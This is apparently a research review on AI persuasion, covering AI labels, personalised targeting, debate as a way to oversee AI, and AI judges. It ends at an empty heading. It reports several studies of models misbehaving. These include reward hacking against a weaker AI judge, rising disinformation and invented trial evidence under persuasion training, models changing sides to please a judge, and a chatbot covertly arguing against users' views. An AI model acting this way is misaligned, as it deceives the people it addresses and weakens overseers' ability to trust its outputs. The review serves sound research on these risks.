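*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The text was the same for all three groups.

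Average support for the policies rose by 9.74 points after the message, though there was no control group, so some of this may have come from asking the question twice. The comparison between labels is more reliable because the researchers assigned them at random. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label (interval −1.7 to 2.0) and 1.0 point less than people who thought a human expert had written the message (interval −2.9 to 0.8). An AI label might therefore weaken a message slightly but leave most of its effect intact.

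Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label accepted that an AI had written the message, so this result wasn't due to people missing or disbelieving the label. When the researchers left out everyone who doubted the label they saw, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points, just short of statistical significance. Older people were an exception and responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

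Several earlier experiments had found that people rated messages lower when they were labelled as AI-written. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people in one experiment found arguments with that label less persuasive, and people in another liked vaccine messages less. But those experiments asked people what they thought of the messages, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether support for a policy changed. This difference can't fully explain the conflicting results, because participants in the Gallegos study also rated the message as equally accurate under every label.

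The content of the messages may matter more. Gallegos and colleagues told GPT-4o to use evidence and expert endorsements, and they corrected its factual errors by hand. They chose policies that few people had strong views on, and they described the AI as an expert, which a legal label probably wouldn't do. They suggest that a label could weaken a message more if it sounds personal. A story about growing up poor loses much of its force once readers know an AI wrote it, while a statistic about college sports is equally true whoever writes it.

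## Does tailoring to the individual add much?

Two well-known results on personalised AI persuasion conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 with a few personal facts was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI that had personal data with AI that didn't, and found that the data added just 0.43 points to the AI's effect.

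### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans for 600 typed debates on 30 questions, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Software randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. Only some opponents could see the person's answers. The topics fell into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, which made 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions with 50 debates each.

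Each debate lasted ten minutes and had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after, and the researchers measured how far they ended up on their opponent's side. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent (95% interval) |
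|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

Only GPT-4 with personal data was clearly more persuasive than the ordinary human opponents. Humans with personal data did no better than those without it, but they got no extra time to read it and work out how to use it.

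### What 64.4% and 81.2% mean

These two figures express the same result. If we pick one person who debated GPT-4 with personal data and another who debated an ordinary human, the person who debated GPT-4 ends up agreeing more with their opponent 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the odds here are 0.644 ÷ 0.356 ≈ 1.81, which is 81% higher than even odds of 1.

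The 64% and 81% figures are increases in the odds of persuading someone, not in the share of people persuaded. Suppose 40% of people who debate a human end up on their opponent's side. The odds are 0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67, and raising them by 81% gives about 1.21, or 55% of people. GPT-4 would therefore win over 15 more people in every hundred.

Ties also matter because they are common on a five-step scale. If 40% of comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would be ahead in about 39% of all comparisons and the human in about 21%.

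Other researchers have misreported both figures. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* gives the 64.4% without mentioning ties. Dalmiere and colleagues describe the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, when it is actually GPT-4's lead over humans. (Some articles quote 81.7% instead, which comes from an earlier version with 820 participants, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024).)

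On average, people who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data ended up 0.36 of a step closer to their opponent's side than people who debated humans without such data, or about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. But part of this gap comes from the comparison group moving the other way. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue.

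### Did the data improve the AI?

Dividing GPT-4's odds ratio with personal data by its odds ratio without it gives 1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49, so the data raised the odds by an estimated 49%. That is a larger gain than GPT-4's estimated 22% advantage over humans when it had no personal data. But the confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher, so the data may have made no difference.

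The researchers originally reported this difference as statistically significant, but withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). If personal data had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, not 4% as first reported. The researchers now say this comparison alone can't establish that personalisation helps GPT-4.

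Hackenburg and colleagues tested the same question on a much larger scale, by randomly deciding whether the AI would use personal data. They tried three methods:

- They added the person's starting attitude, and the person's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models to imitate persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the same information and nine other facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
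- They gave all of this information to the reward model that chose among possible replies.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The typical AI in the study moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased its effect by about a twentieth. Instructing the AI to rely on information added more than five times as much as personalisation did.

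The smaller study, by Salvi and colleagues, was far too imprecise to detect a gain of 0.43 points, which would have required roughly 200 times as many debates. On a 0–100 scale, the interval around GPT-4's 9-point lead over humans runs from about 3 to 15 points. The results are therefore compatible with either a small or a large benefit from personal data.

The effect of tailoring looked larger in the debates, but better data can't be the reason, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models more relevant information. A person's own explanation of their view should be more useful to a persuader than their employment status.

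The format of the debates might explain some of the difference. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose its arguments carefully. They found that personal data made no meaningful difference to its writing style, and suspect that the data instead changed which issues it raised. In a nine-minute conversation, an AI can try several arguments and respond to what the listener says, so a profile may help it less. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both message length and the AI's access to personal data.

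### When tailoring can help

Tailoring only helps if different people respond best to different messages. Imagine a campaign with two messages and two groups of voters:

| | Group 1 (60% of people) | Group 2 (40% of people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 6 points | 2 points | 4.4 points |
| Message B | 3 points | 5 points | 3.8 points |
| Best message for each group | 6 points | 5 points | 5.6 points |

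If the campaign has to send everyone the same message, it should choose A, which moves people by 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 points on average. Sending A to group 1 and B to group 2 raises the average to 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6 points. The gain of 1.2 points comes entirely from group 2, which is 40% of the audience and moves 3 points further with B.

Now suppose the effects on group 2 are reversed, so that A moves them by 5 points and B by 2. Both groups then respond best to A, so the campaign should send A to everyone and tailoring adds nothing. Group 1 still moves further than group 2, but that difference doesn't help the campaign choose a message.

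The campaign also has to know who belongs to which group. In the original example, if it identifies people correctly 80% of the time, the average effect falls to 5.0 points, which halves the gain from tailoring. At 60% accuracy, tailoring does no better than treating everyone as group 1 and sending them all A, and below 60% it does worse.

### Microtargeting before and after chatbots

Political microtargeting became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target ads in the 2016 American election. A 2022 experiment with video ads by Tappin, Rand and colleagues provides some of the best evidence that targeting can work. Its first round of tests produced the numbers a real campaign would need to fill in a table like the one above.

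Even so, the benefit depended heavily on the issue. Both matched and random ads moved opinions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Only matched ads clearly moved opinions on an immigration bill, according to Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. The 70% advantage the researchers found for matching can look impressive even if the best single ad does little, since going from 1 point to 1.7 is also a 70% gain.

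Rand told MIT News that political campaigns also get worse feedback than businesses. A company can see whether someone bought its product after seeing an ad, but a campaign rarely finds out whether an ad changed someone's vote.

Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about a reader, but no measurements of how different groups had responded to messages, and asked it to write a suitable message. They also tested a generic message intended to be the best for everyone and messages tailored to the wrong facts.

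| Issue | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong facts | Best generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The table shows persuasive effects in points. On China and NATO, generic messages did better than tailored ones by more than chance would easily explain. Using more facts didn't clearly help either. Each additional fact was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

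On NATO, the generic message beat both kinds of tailored message, so a campaign would have done better not to tailor. Comparing only the tailored messages would have made tailoring look effective, because those based on correct facts about the reader beat those based on incorrect ones by 4.7 points.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced the many views within a group to a stereotype, much like a campaign that puts too many people in the wrong group. They also stress in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they tested one model with one way of instructing it, so their result may be a lower bound on what AI tailoring can do.

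Research on personality is more favourable to tailoring, but its measures are weaker. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon and colleagues found a small but consistent advantage for ads whose style fitted the reader's personality. They estimated that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. However, the study counted people as persuaded if they rated the ad as persuasive, not if they changed their minds about the issue. It also compared good matches with poor ones, and the NATO messages show that this can make tailoring look better than it is. In three later studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that warning people about the targeting didn't remove the advantage (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

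The evidence from donations is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of AI-written appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, and appeals personalised to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. After their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues warned that findings about how personalisation affects attitudes may not apply to behaviour.

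### Memory and longer relationships

Most of these experiments gave the persuader a short profile and a single chance to use it. A chatbot that someone talks to every day can learn far more about them, and they may come to trust it.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of individual tailoring, involved 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. A second group's chatbot received a profile based on a questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality, which typically took 26 minutes to complete. A third group's chatbot had no personal information.

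People felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by and rated it as more competent and useful, but these feelings grew about as much without personal information as with it. Participants noticed the personalisation, so a failure to use the personal information doesn't explain the lack of a difference. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalise may have put people off.

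Memory may have had some effects. Over the five days, the rate at which people revealed personal information grew faster if their chatbot remembered them, which would give a persuader more information to use. These people also accepted slightly more of the AI's plausible suggestions in a separate task about unusual uses for a household object, though not more of its impossible ones. These results were exploratory, and chance could explain them. The chatbots were also giving advice, not trying to change political views.

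Velez and colleagues tried to change political views over a longer period. They built a chatbot for 3,160 registered voters and asked those who already used AI to bring over a document describing their preferences. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbots of some participants quietly argued against those participants' views of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or roughly 1 point on a 0–100 scale. A single openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot built into the final survey shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points.

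Familiarity with the chatbot therefore didn't make up for the lack of a proper argument. People who had trusted the chatbot beforehand seemed to move further than those who hadn't (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't show what personal data added, because the researchers didn't randomly vary whether the chatbot had it. The covert arguments were also brief and rare, and 40% of the people assigned to them never saw one. A direct test would have a familiar chatbot argue openly, with and without its memory of the person.

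A system could also remember how someone responded to earlier attempts at persuasion. *MERIT* (2026) describes a design for persuading the same person repeatedly over several years. The system stores past conversations, estimates of the person's trust and receptiveness, the strategies that worked, and any concessions made. This data is more useful than age or party because it records the person's own responses.

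But one person provides very little data. Suppose personal stories move someone 2 points further than statistics do, while the person's answers vary by about 5 points between conversations for unrelated reasons. To distinguish the difference from chance, the system would need about 50 conversations using stories and 50 using statistics, with the person's attitude measured after each one. It could learn faster by also using the responses of similar people, but then it would be relying on group patterns again, which have added little so far.

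## When judges hear both sides, does the truth win?

In most persuasion experiments, the listener hears only from the AI. But as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, decisions about government, legislation and investment usually involve rivals competing to persuade the same people. An opponent could cancel much of the gain from tuning arguments to the audience. If tuning makes each side 3 points more persuasive, a listener who hears both ends up with about the same view as if neither had tuned its arguments.

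The two sides' gains won't cancel if one side has better data about the audience. An opponent may also be unable to do much about a judge who rewards fluent presentation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 369 people read debates about detective stories, with two AIs accusing different suspects. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a style likely to sway people, for example by making them longer or adding professional-sounding jargon. This shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

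That may overstate what style can do against a live opponent. The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so that side could not point out the padding or faulty logic. They also kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI models. People who correctly identified which side had used the slanted style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, so an opponent who drew attention to the style might have reduced its effect.

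### Using debate to help a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs answer a question, then take turns arguing to convince a human judge. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples shows how this could work. Suppose an AI, Alice, gives a false count of the prime numbers below a million. She must also give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They then split that half in the same way, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge can catch the lie by checking whether that number is prime, without counting all the primes.

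In one test, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels, but 88.9% when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The liar could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them.

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might accept a false statement they already believed, no matter what the opposing debater said. They expected skilled debaters to learn to influence such biases. This would help if biases are easier to reduce than to strengthen, and do harm otherwise.

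Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with language models. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and the judge isn't told when.

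Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76%.

Khan and colleagues also tuned the debaters and consultants to the judge by selecting the best of up to 16 versions of each argument (best-of-k selection). Tuning a lone consultant made AI judges less accurate, because it helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Tuning both debaters made the judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more. The researchers measured these changes with AI judges, so people might respond differently.

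The debates also had a safeguard that most political arguments lack. Software marked every quotation that appeared in the story, and the judges were told to trust only the marked ones. The researchers acknowledge that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story.

### Judges who already have a view

Judges have no strong feelings about the plot of an unfamiliar story, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From 650 people, they selected as judges 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as one that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific articles.

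Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The debaters and consultants all had sources to cite. The table shows how often judges were right before and after, across 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
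| Sceptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Among sceptics, though, final accuracy was only 4.7 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy, a gap that chance could explain. Each of the 68 judges also took part in several sessions, so the results come from fewer independent opinions than sessions.

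The consultants persuaded judges both toward and away from the correct answer. When a consultant argued against a judge's answer, the judge gave it up about half of the time if it was right and about three quarters of the time if it was wrong. Accuracy didn't improve overall because the judges started with more right answers than wrong ones.

Consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, also left them with misplaced confidence. The researchers measured this with a Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and someone who reported 50% confidence every time would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always reported 50%.

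### Does it matter if the debaters know the judge?

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with simulated judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge and asked it to decide as that person would. The simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the profile and could adapt to it, and 77.3% when they didn't.

If each figure comes from about 448 debates, as the human results do, chance alone would often produce a gap of 2 or 3 percentage points. The result is therefore not good evidence that tuning to the judge made verdicts more accurate. There is also no sign that tuning helped the side with the false answer more, which would have lowered accuracy.

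But tuning may still have influenced the judges. Both debaters had the profile, so their gains could have cancelled out. To find out, researchers would have to give the profile to only one debater, sometimes the one with the right answer and sometimes the other.

The profiles seemed to make the AI judges more accurate, since GPT-4o without one scored 69.8%, almost the same as the humans. But they didn't make it agree more often with the human judges' verdicts on debates, which it matched 66.1% of the time with a profile and 67.9% without one. An experiment on these judges may therefore be a poor guide to how the people they imitate would respond to tuning.

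### People improved more consistently than AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten developments in science and technology. They wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each development. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the statements in turns of up to 100 words. Each person judged only one claim, and about half began with a false belief about the wider topic.

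Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the main debate group and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group, about 92 people based on the percentages, started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its gain is less impressive than it looks. If they had all ignored the debate and guessed again, their accuracy would probably have risen to about 50%.

Two other groups also read debates, then discussed the claims with other people or with AIs. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59% after the debate, a gain that is harder to explain by low initial accuracy. The discussions then added little. Letting small groups vote, with more weight for confident members, worked better, raising group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

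Debate's effect on AI judges' accuracy varied by model. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain that drop. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed some AI judges to start from a false belief about the topic, debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors but made GPT-5.2 less accurate.

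Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Their AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, whereas the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment couldn't have known the answer without the story. Carro and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Several of Carro and colleagues' AI judges were close to the debaters in ability.

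The study is also limited because the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having specialists check them, and because the questions needed specialist knowledge but little complicated reasoning.

### Are models more persuasive when they argue for what they already hold?

If false positions are harder to defend, a model might also argue less well against its own view. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on 145 questions with no agreed answer, including moral ones. They treated a position as a model's own if the model gave it repeatedly, even when they reworded the question.

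The researchers told four models that the judge leaned against their view, and asked them to choose a side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's supposed side, which they rarely did without a description of the judge. This was a crude way of fitting arguments to the audience, since the models changed their position and not just their wording.

Yet all four models won more often when they argued for the position they already held, even though GPT-5, when comparing individual arguments, rated their arguments against that position as clearer and more relevant.

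A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the debaters. The judge, another language model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. Models trained on similar text in similar ways may share many opinions, so a model arguing for its own view would often be arguing for the judge's view too.

The researchers also told the judge to be objective and didn't give it the views they had described to the debaters. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models that switched sides to match those views would have won over a judge who held them.

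### Can AI judges stand in for people?

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 AI judges on 631 opening speeches that people had rated from 1 to 5 in IBM's tests of Project Debater. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, and larger models generally did better than the smallest ones.

Even the best models used the scale differently from people. Qwen-72B gave human experts' speeches an average of about 4, as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. A system that practised on such a judge would rank good and bad speeches roughly correctly but overestimate how much better the good ones were.

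The five best judges, one from each model family, also preferred new speeches by GPT-4.1 to those by human experts. No people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, and the judges' agreement with people about older, less polished speeches doesn't guarantee that people would share this preference. The human speeches were transcripts of people talking, while GPT-4.1 wrote tidy paragraphs with an introduction, three arguments and a summary. Sternlicht and colleagues suspect that this structure may explain part of the preference. The study didn't test rebuttals.

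A persuader trained on an AI judge's approval could learn to exploit such preferences. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, showed this with mathematics problems whose answers they could check. They trained a Gemini model to convince a weaker Gemini judge that its solutions were correct. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions, but fewer of them were right. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

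The researchers then also trained the model to play a critic who argued to the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge stayed reliable much longer. The table shows the best accuracy the model reached on new problems under each kind of training.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Checking against the correct answer | 77.3% |

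The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth ((74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6)). The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of falling. This matters because a developer without correct answers to compare against wouldn't know when to stop training.

Adding an opponent wasn't enough to solve the problem. In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, though that left less room for valid objections. They describe similar work by another team in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

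### Questions without a correct answer

Researchers could calculate accuracy in these studies because they knew who had committed the crime, what happened in the story or which number solved the problem. They have no such answer for whether Britain should adopt proportional representation. Two debaters can correct each other's figures for how many seats each party would have won at the last election, but even when they agree on those, they may still disagree about whether proportional results matter more than having a single local representative. Splitting the argument into smaller parts, as with the prime numbers, won't settle that for the judge.

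We can't show that a more persuasive debater on such a question has brought the judge closer to the truth, so the encouraging result from Khan and colleagues doesn't apply there. Debate might still help voters by exposing false claims and showing them what the other side thinks.

Researchers can also test whether verdicts depend on things that should be irrelevant, such as who speaks last. When Carro and colleagues had models take turns debating contested questions, the AI judge favoured the second speaker more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings. In Liu and colleagues' detective stories, by contrast, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But that side spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the gap may be only because the latter two mysteries were harder.

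## Does optimising for approval make arguments less truthful, and is that manipulation?

When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to win a judge's approval, the judge approved more of its solutions, but fewer of them were correct. A system trained to persuade voters has the same weakness, because it is rewarded for changing minds whether or not its claims are true. If hospital waiting lists fell by 4%, but saying they fell by 40% shifts voters' opinions more, training will favour the false figure, even if nobody wanted the system to lie.

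Errors can also increase without being rewarded. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes one explanation, that a model asked for enough facts eventually runs out of good ones. A developer who removes false claims will lose some persuasive effect if they persuade better than true ones, but should lose little if they are only a by-product of making so many claims.

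### Training on simulated voters

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for simulated votes. The title is their name for competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty and safety. Each model read a congressional candidate's biography and wrote two campaign statements. GPT-4o-mini played twenty voters with different life stories, who chose between the two statements. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the statement that most voters preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the voters' reasons.

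GPT-4o then compared statements about new candidates with their biographies and flagged disinformation.

| Model and training | Simulated votes won against the untrained model | Statements with disinformation, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitation | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Llama, imitation | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |

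Disinformation rose by 22 to 27%, or 13 to 15 extra statements per thousand, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. With 1,024 statements per model, chance alone would produce an increase that large about one time in five or six. The result is more credible because both models changed in the same direction, but it isn't strong evidence. The paper's summary pairs the largest gain in votes, 4.9 percentage points, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models.

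Populist language also became more common, rising from 26.7% to about 30% of Qwen's statements and from 23% to about 25% of Llama's. In one example, a candidate went from being a "defender of our Constitution" to opposing "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. El and Zou count populist language as a harm because it divides people and oversimplifies issues, but a populist statement can be true.

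Similar tests covered sales pitches and social media posts. The clearest increase was in disinformation in Qwen's posts about news stories, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8% after training with text feedback. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from the 78 in the article to 80. But disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the same training, even though simulated readers preferred the trained version. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products slightly more often after training but won almost no extra customers, so the false claims don't seem to have helped it.

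The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they gave the simulated voters only characteristics such as age, education and income instead of life stories, the trained models won even more votes, up to 57.1%. Election disinformation did not increase on average, but populist language still rose by 19% in relative terms.

El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people. Participants chose between pitches Llama wrote before and after training, and preferred the later version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is good evidence that practice on simulated customers can make pitches more appealing to real ones. It doesn't show that real voters would prefer the campaign statements, or that false claims made the pitches more appealing. El and Zou note that real people can use outside knowledge and may punish a persuader for making things up.

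### A prosecutor that invents evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* found a much larger increase in false claims. In its experiment, language models prosecuted cases from the Old Bailey before a simulated juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count claims that had no basis in it.

A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters trained on a stubborn juror who started out only 10% sure of guilt. The model raised the juror's belief by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 after. Its fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. It made up evidence in nearly every trial with the stubborn juror, compared with 73% of trials when it had trained with a neutral one.

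The tactics most closely associated with success included fabrication, misrepresentation and pressing the juror to update their belief. Logical argument was also among them, so the model could have earned its rewards honestly.

Some of the fabrications were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. The researchers asked the model whether claims it had made up were facts about the case. As training went on, it became worse at recognising the same fabrications. It also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of a trial than when asked separately. Training to persuade had apparently weakened its ability to tell what the evidence supported.

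A campaign chatbot may have less reason to invent things than the prosecutor, who had a short list of evidence and soon had nothing new to add. A chatbot arguing about immigration or taxes can draw on a huge number of real facts. The same language model also played the juror and checked for fabrications, so the fabrication count isn't independent.

Rewarding persuasion doesn't always make a model less accurate. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) compared debate strategies selected for persuasiveness with strategies selected for reaching correct answers. The persuasive ones did worse on the questions used in training but often did as well or better on new ones. This fits the earlier evidence that errors can count against a model in a debate, while a chatbot talking alone to a voter has no opponent to expose them.

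### Fact-checking real conversations

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a smaller set of claims, the ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When the researchers told the most persuasive models to rely on information, the models became more persuasive, but a smaller share of their claims was accurate.

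| Model | Accurate claims with the information instruction | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The instruction asked for high-quality facts, so the models weren't being told to be careless. GPT-4o's numbers are consistent with it running out of good facts. It made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction and fewer than 10 without it. Using 25 and 10 as rough figures, the instruction added about 8 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones. Nearly half of the extra claims were wrong, compared with about a fifth of the claims it made without the instruction.

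Post-training affected accuracy too. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Adding a reward model to the Llama models lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points. Training them to imitate persuasive conversations raised it by 4.9 points, without a detectable change in persuasion. A developer can therefore make a model more accurate without making it noticeably less persuasive, at least when starting from those Llama models.

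Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation. Such a system would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average version made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

To test whether the false claims were persuading people, the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information. This didn't make it more persuasive. Its estimated effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that chance could explain. But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment is a weak test of whether false claims persuade.

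Another analysis supports this. Across all versions of the AI, making more inaccurate claims didn't predict more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Falsehoods in these conversations seem to be more a by-product of making many claims than a reason the AI persuaded people.

### Errors on the right and left

In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Vargiu and Nai report that this happened across countries and language models, even though the instructions required the chatbots to stick to the truth.

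They attribute the gap to imbalances in what the models "know". 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* notes that right-leaning politicians and members of the public also tend to share more inaccurate information online. A model trained on that material might repeat it. The gap could also come from the particular candidates, since a chatbot defending a politician may repeat that politician's false statements. The experiments covered only one candidate from each side in each of three elections, so they can't separate these explanations.

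The errors don't seem to have made the right-leaning chatbots less persuasive in Canada or Poland, where they moved preferences about as much as their rivals did. In an article quoted by Science News, the political scientist Lisa Argyle called such fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance". Her claim goes beyond what the experiments show, but the results give campaigns little reason to expect that voters will filter out the errors.

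### Do listeners notice?

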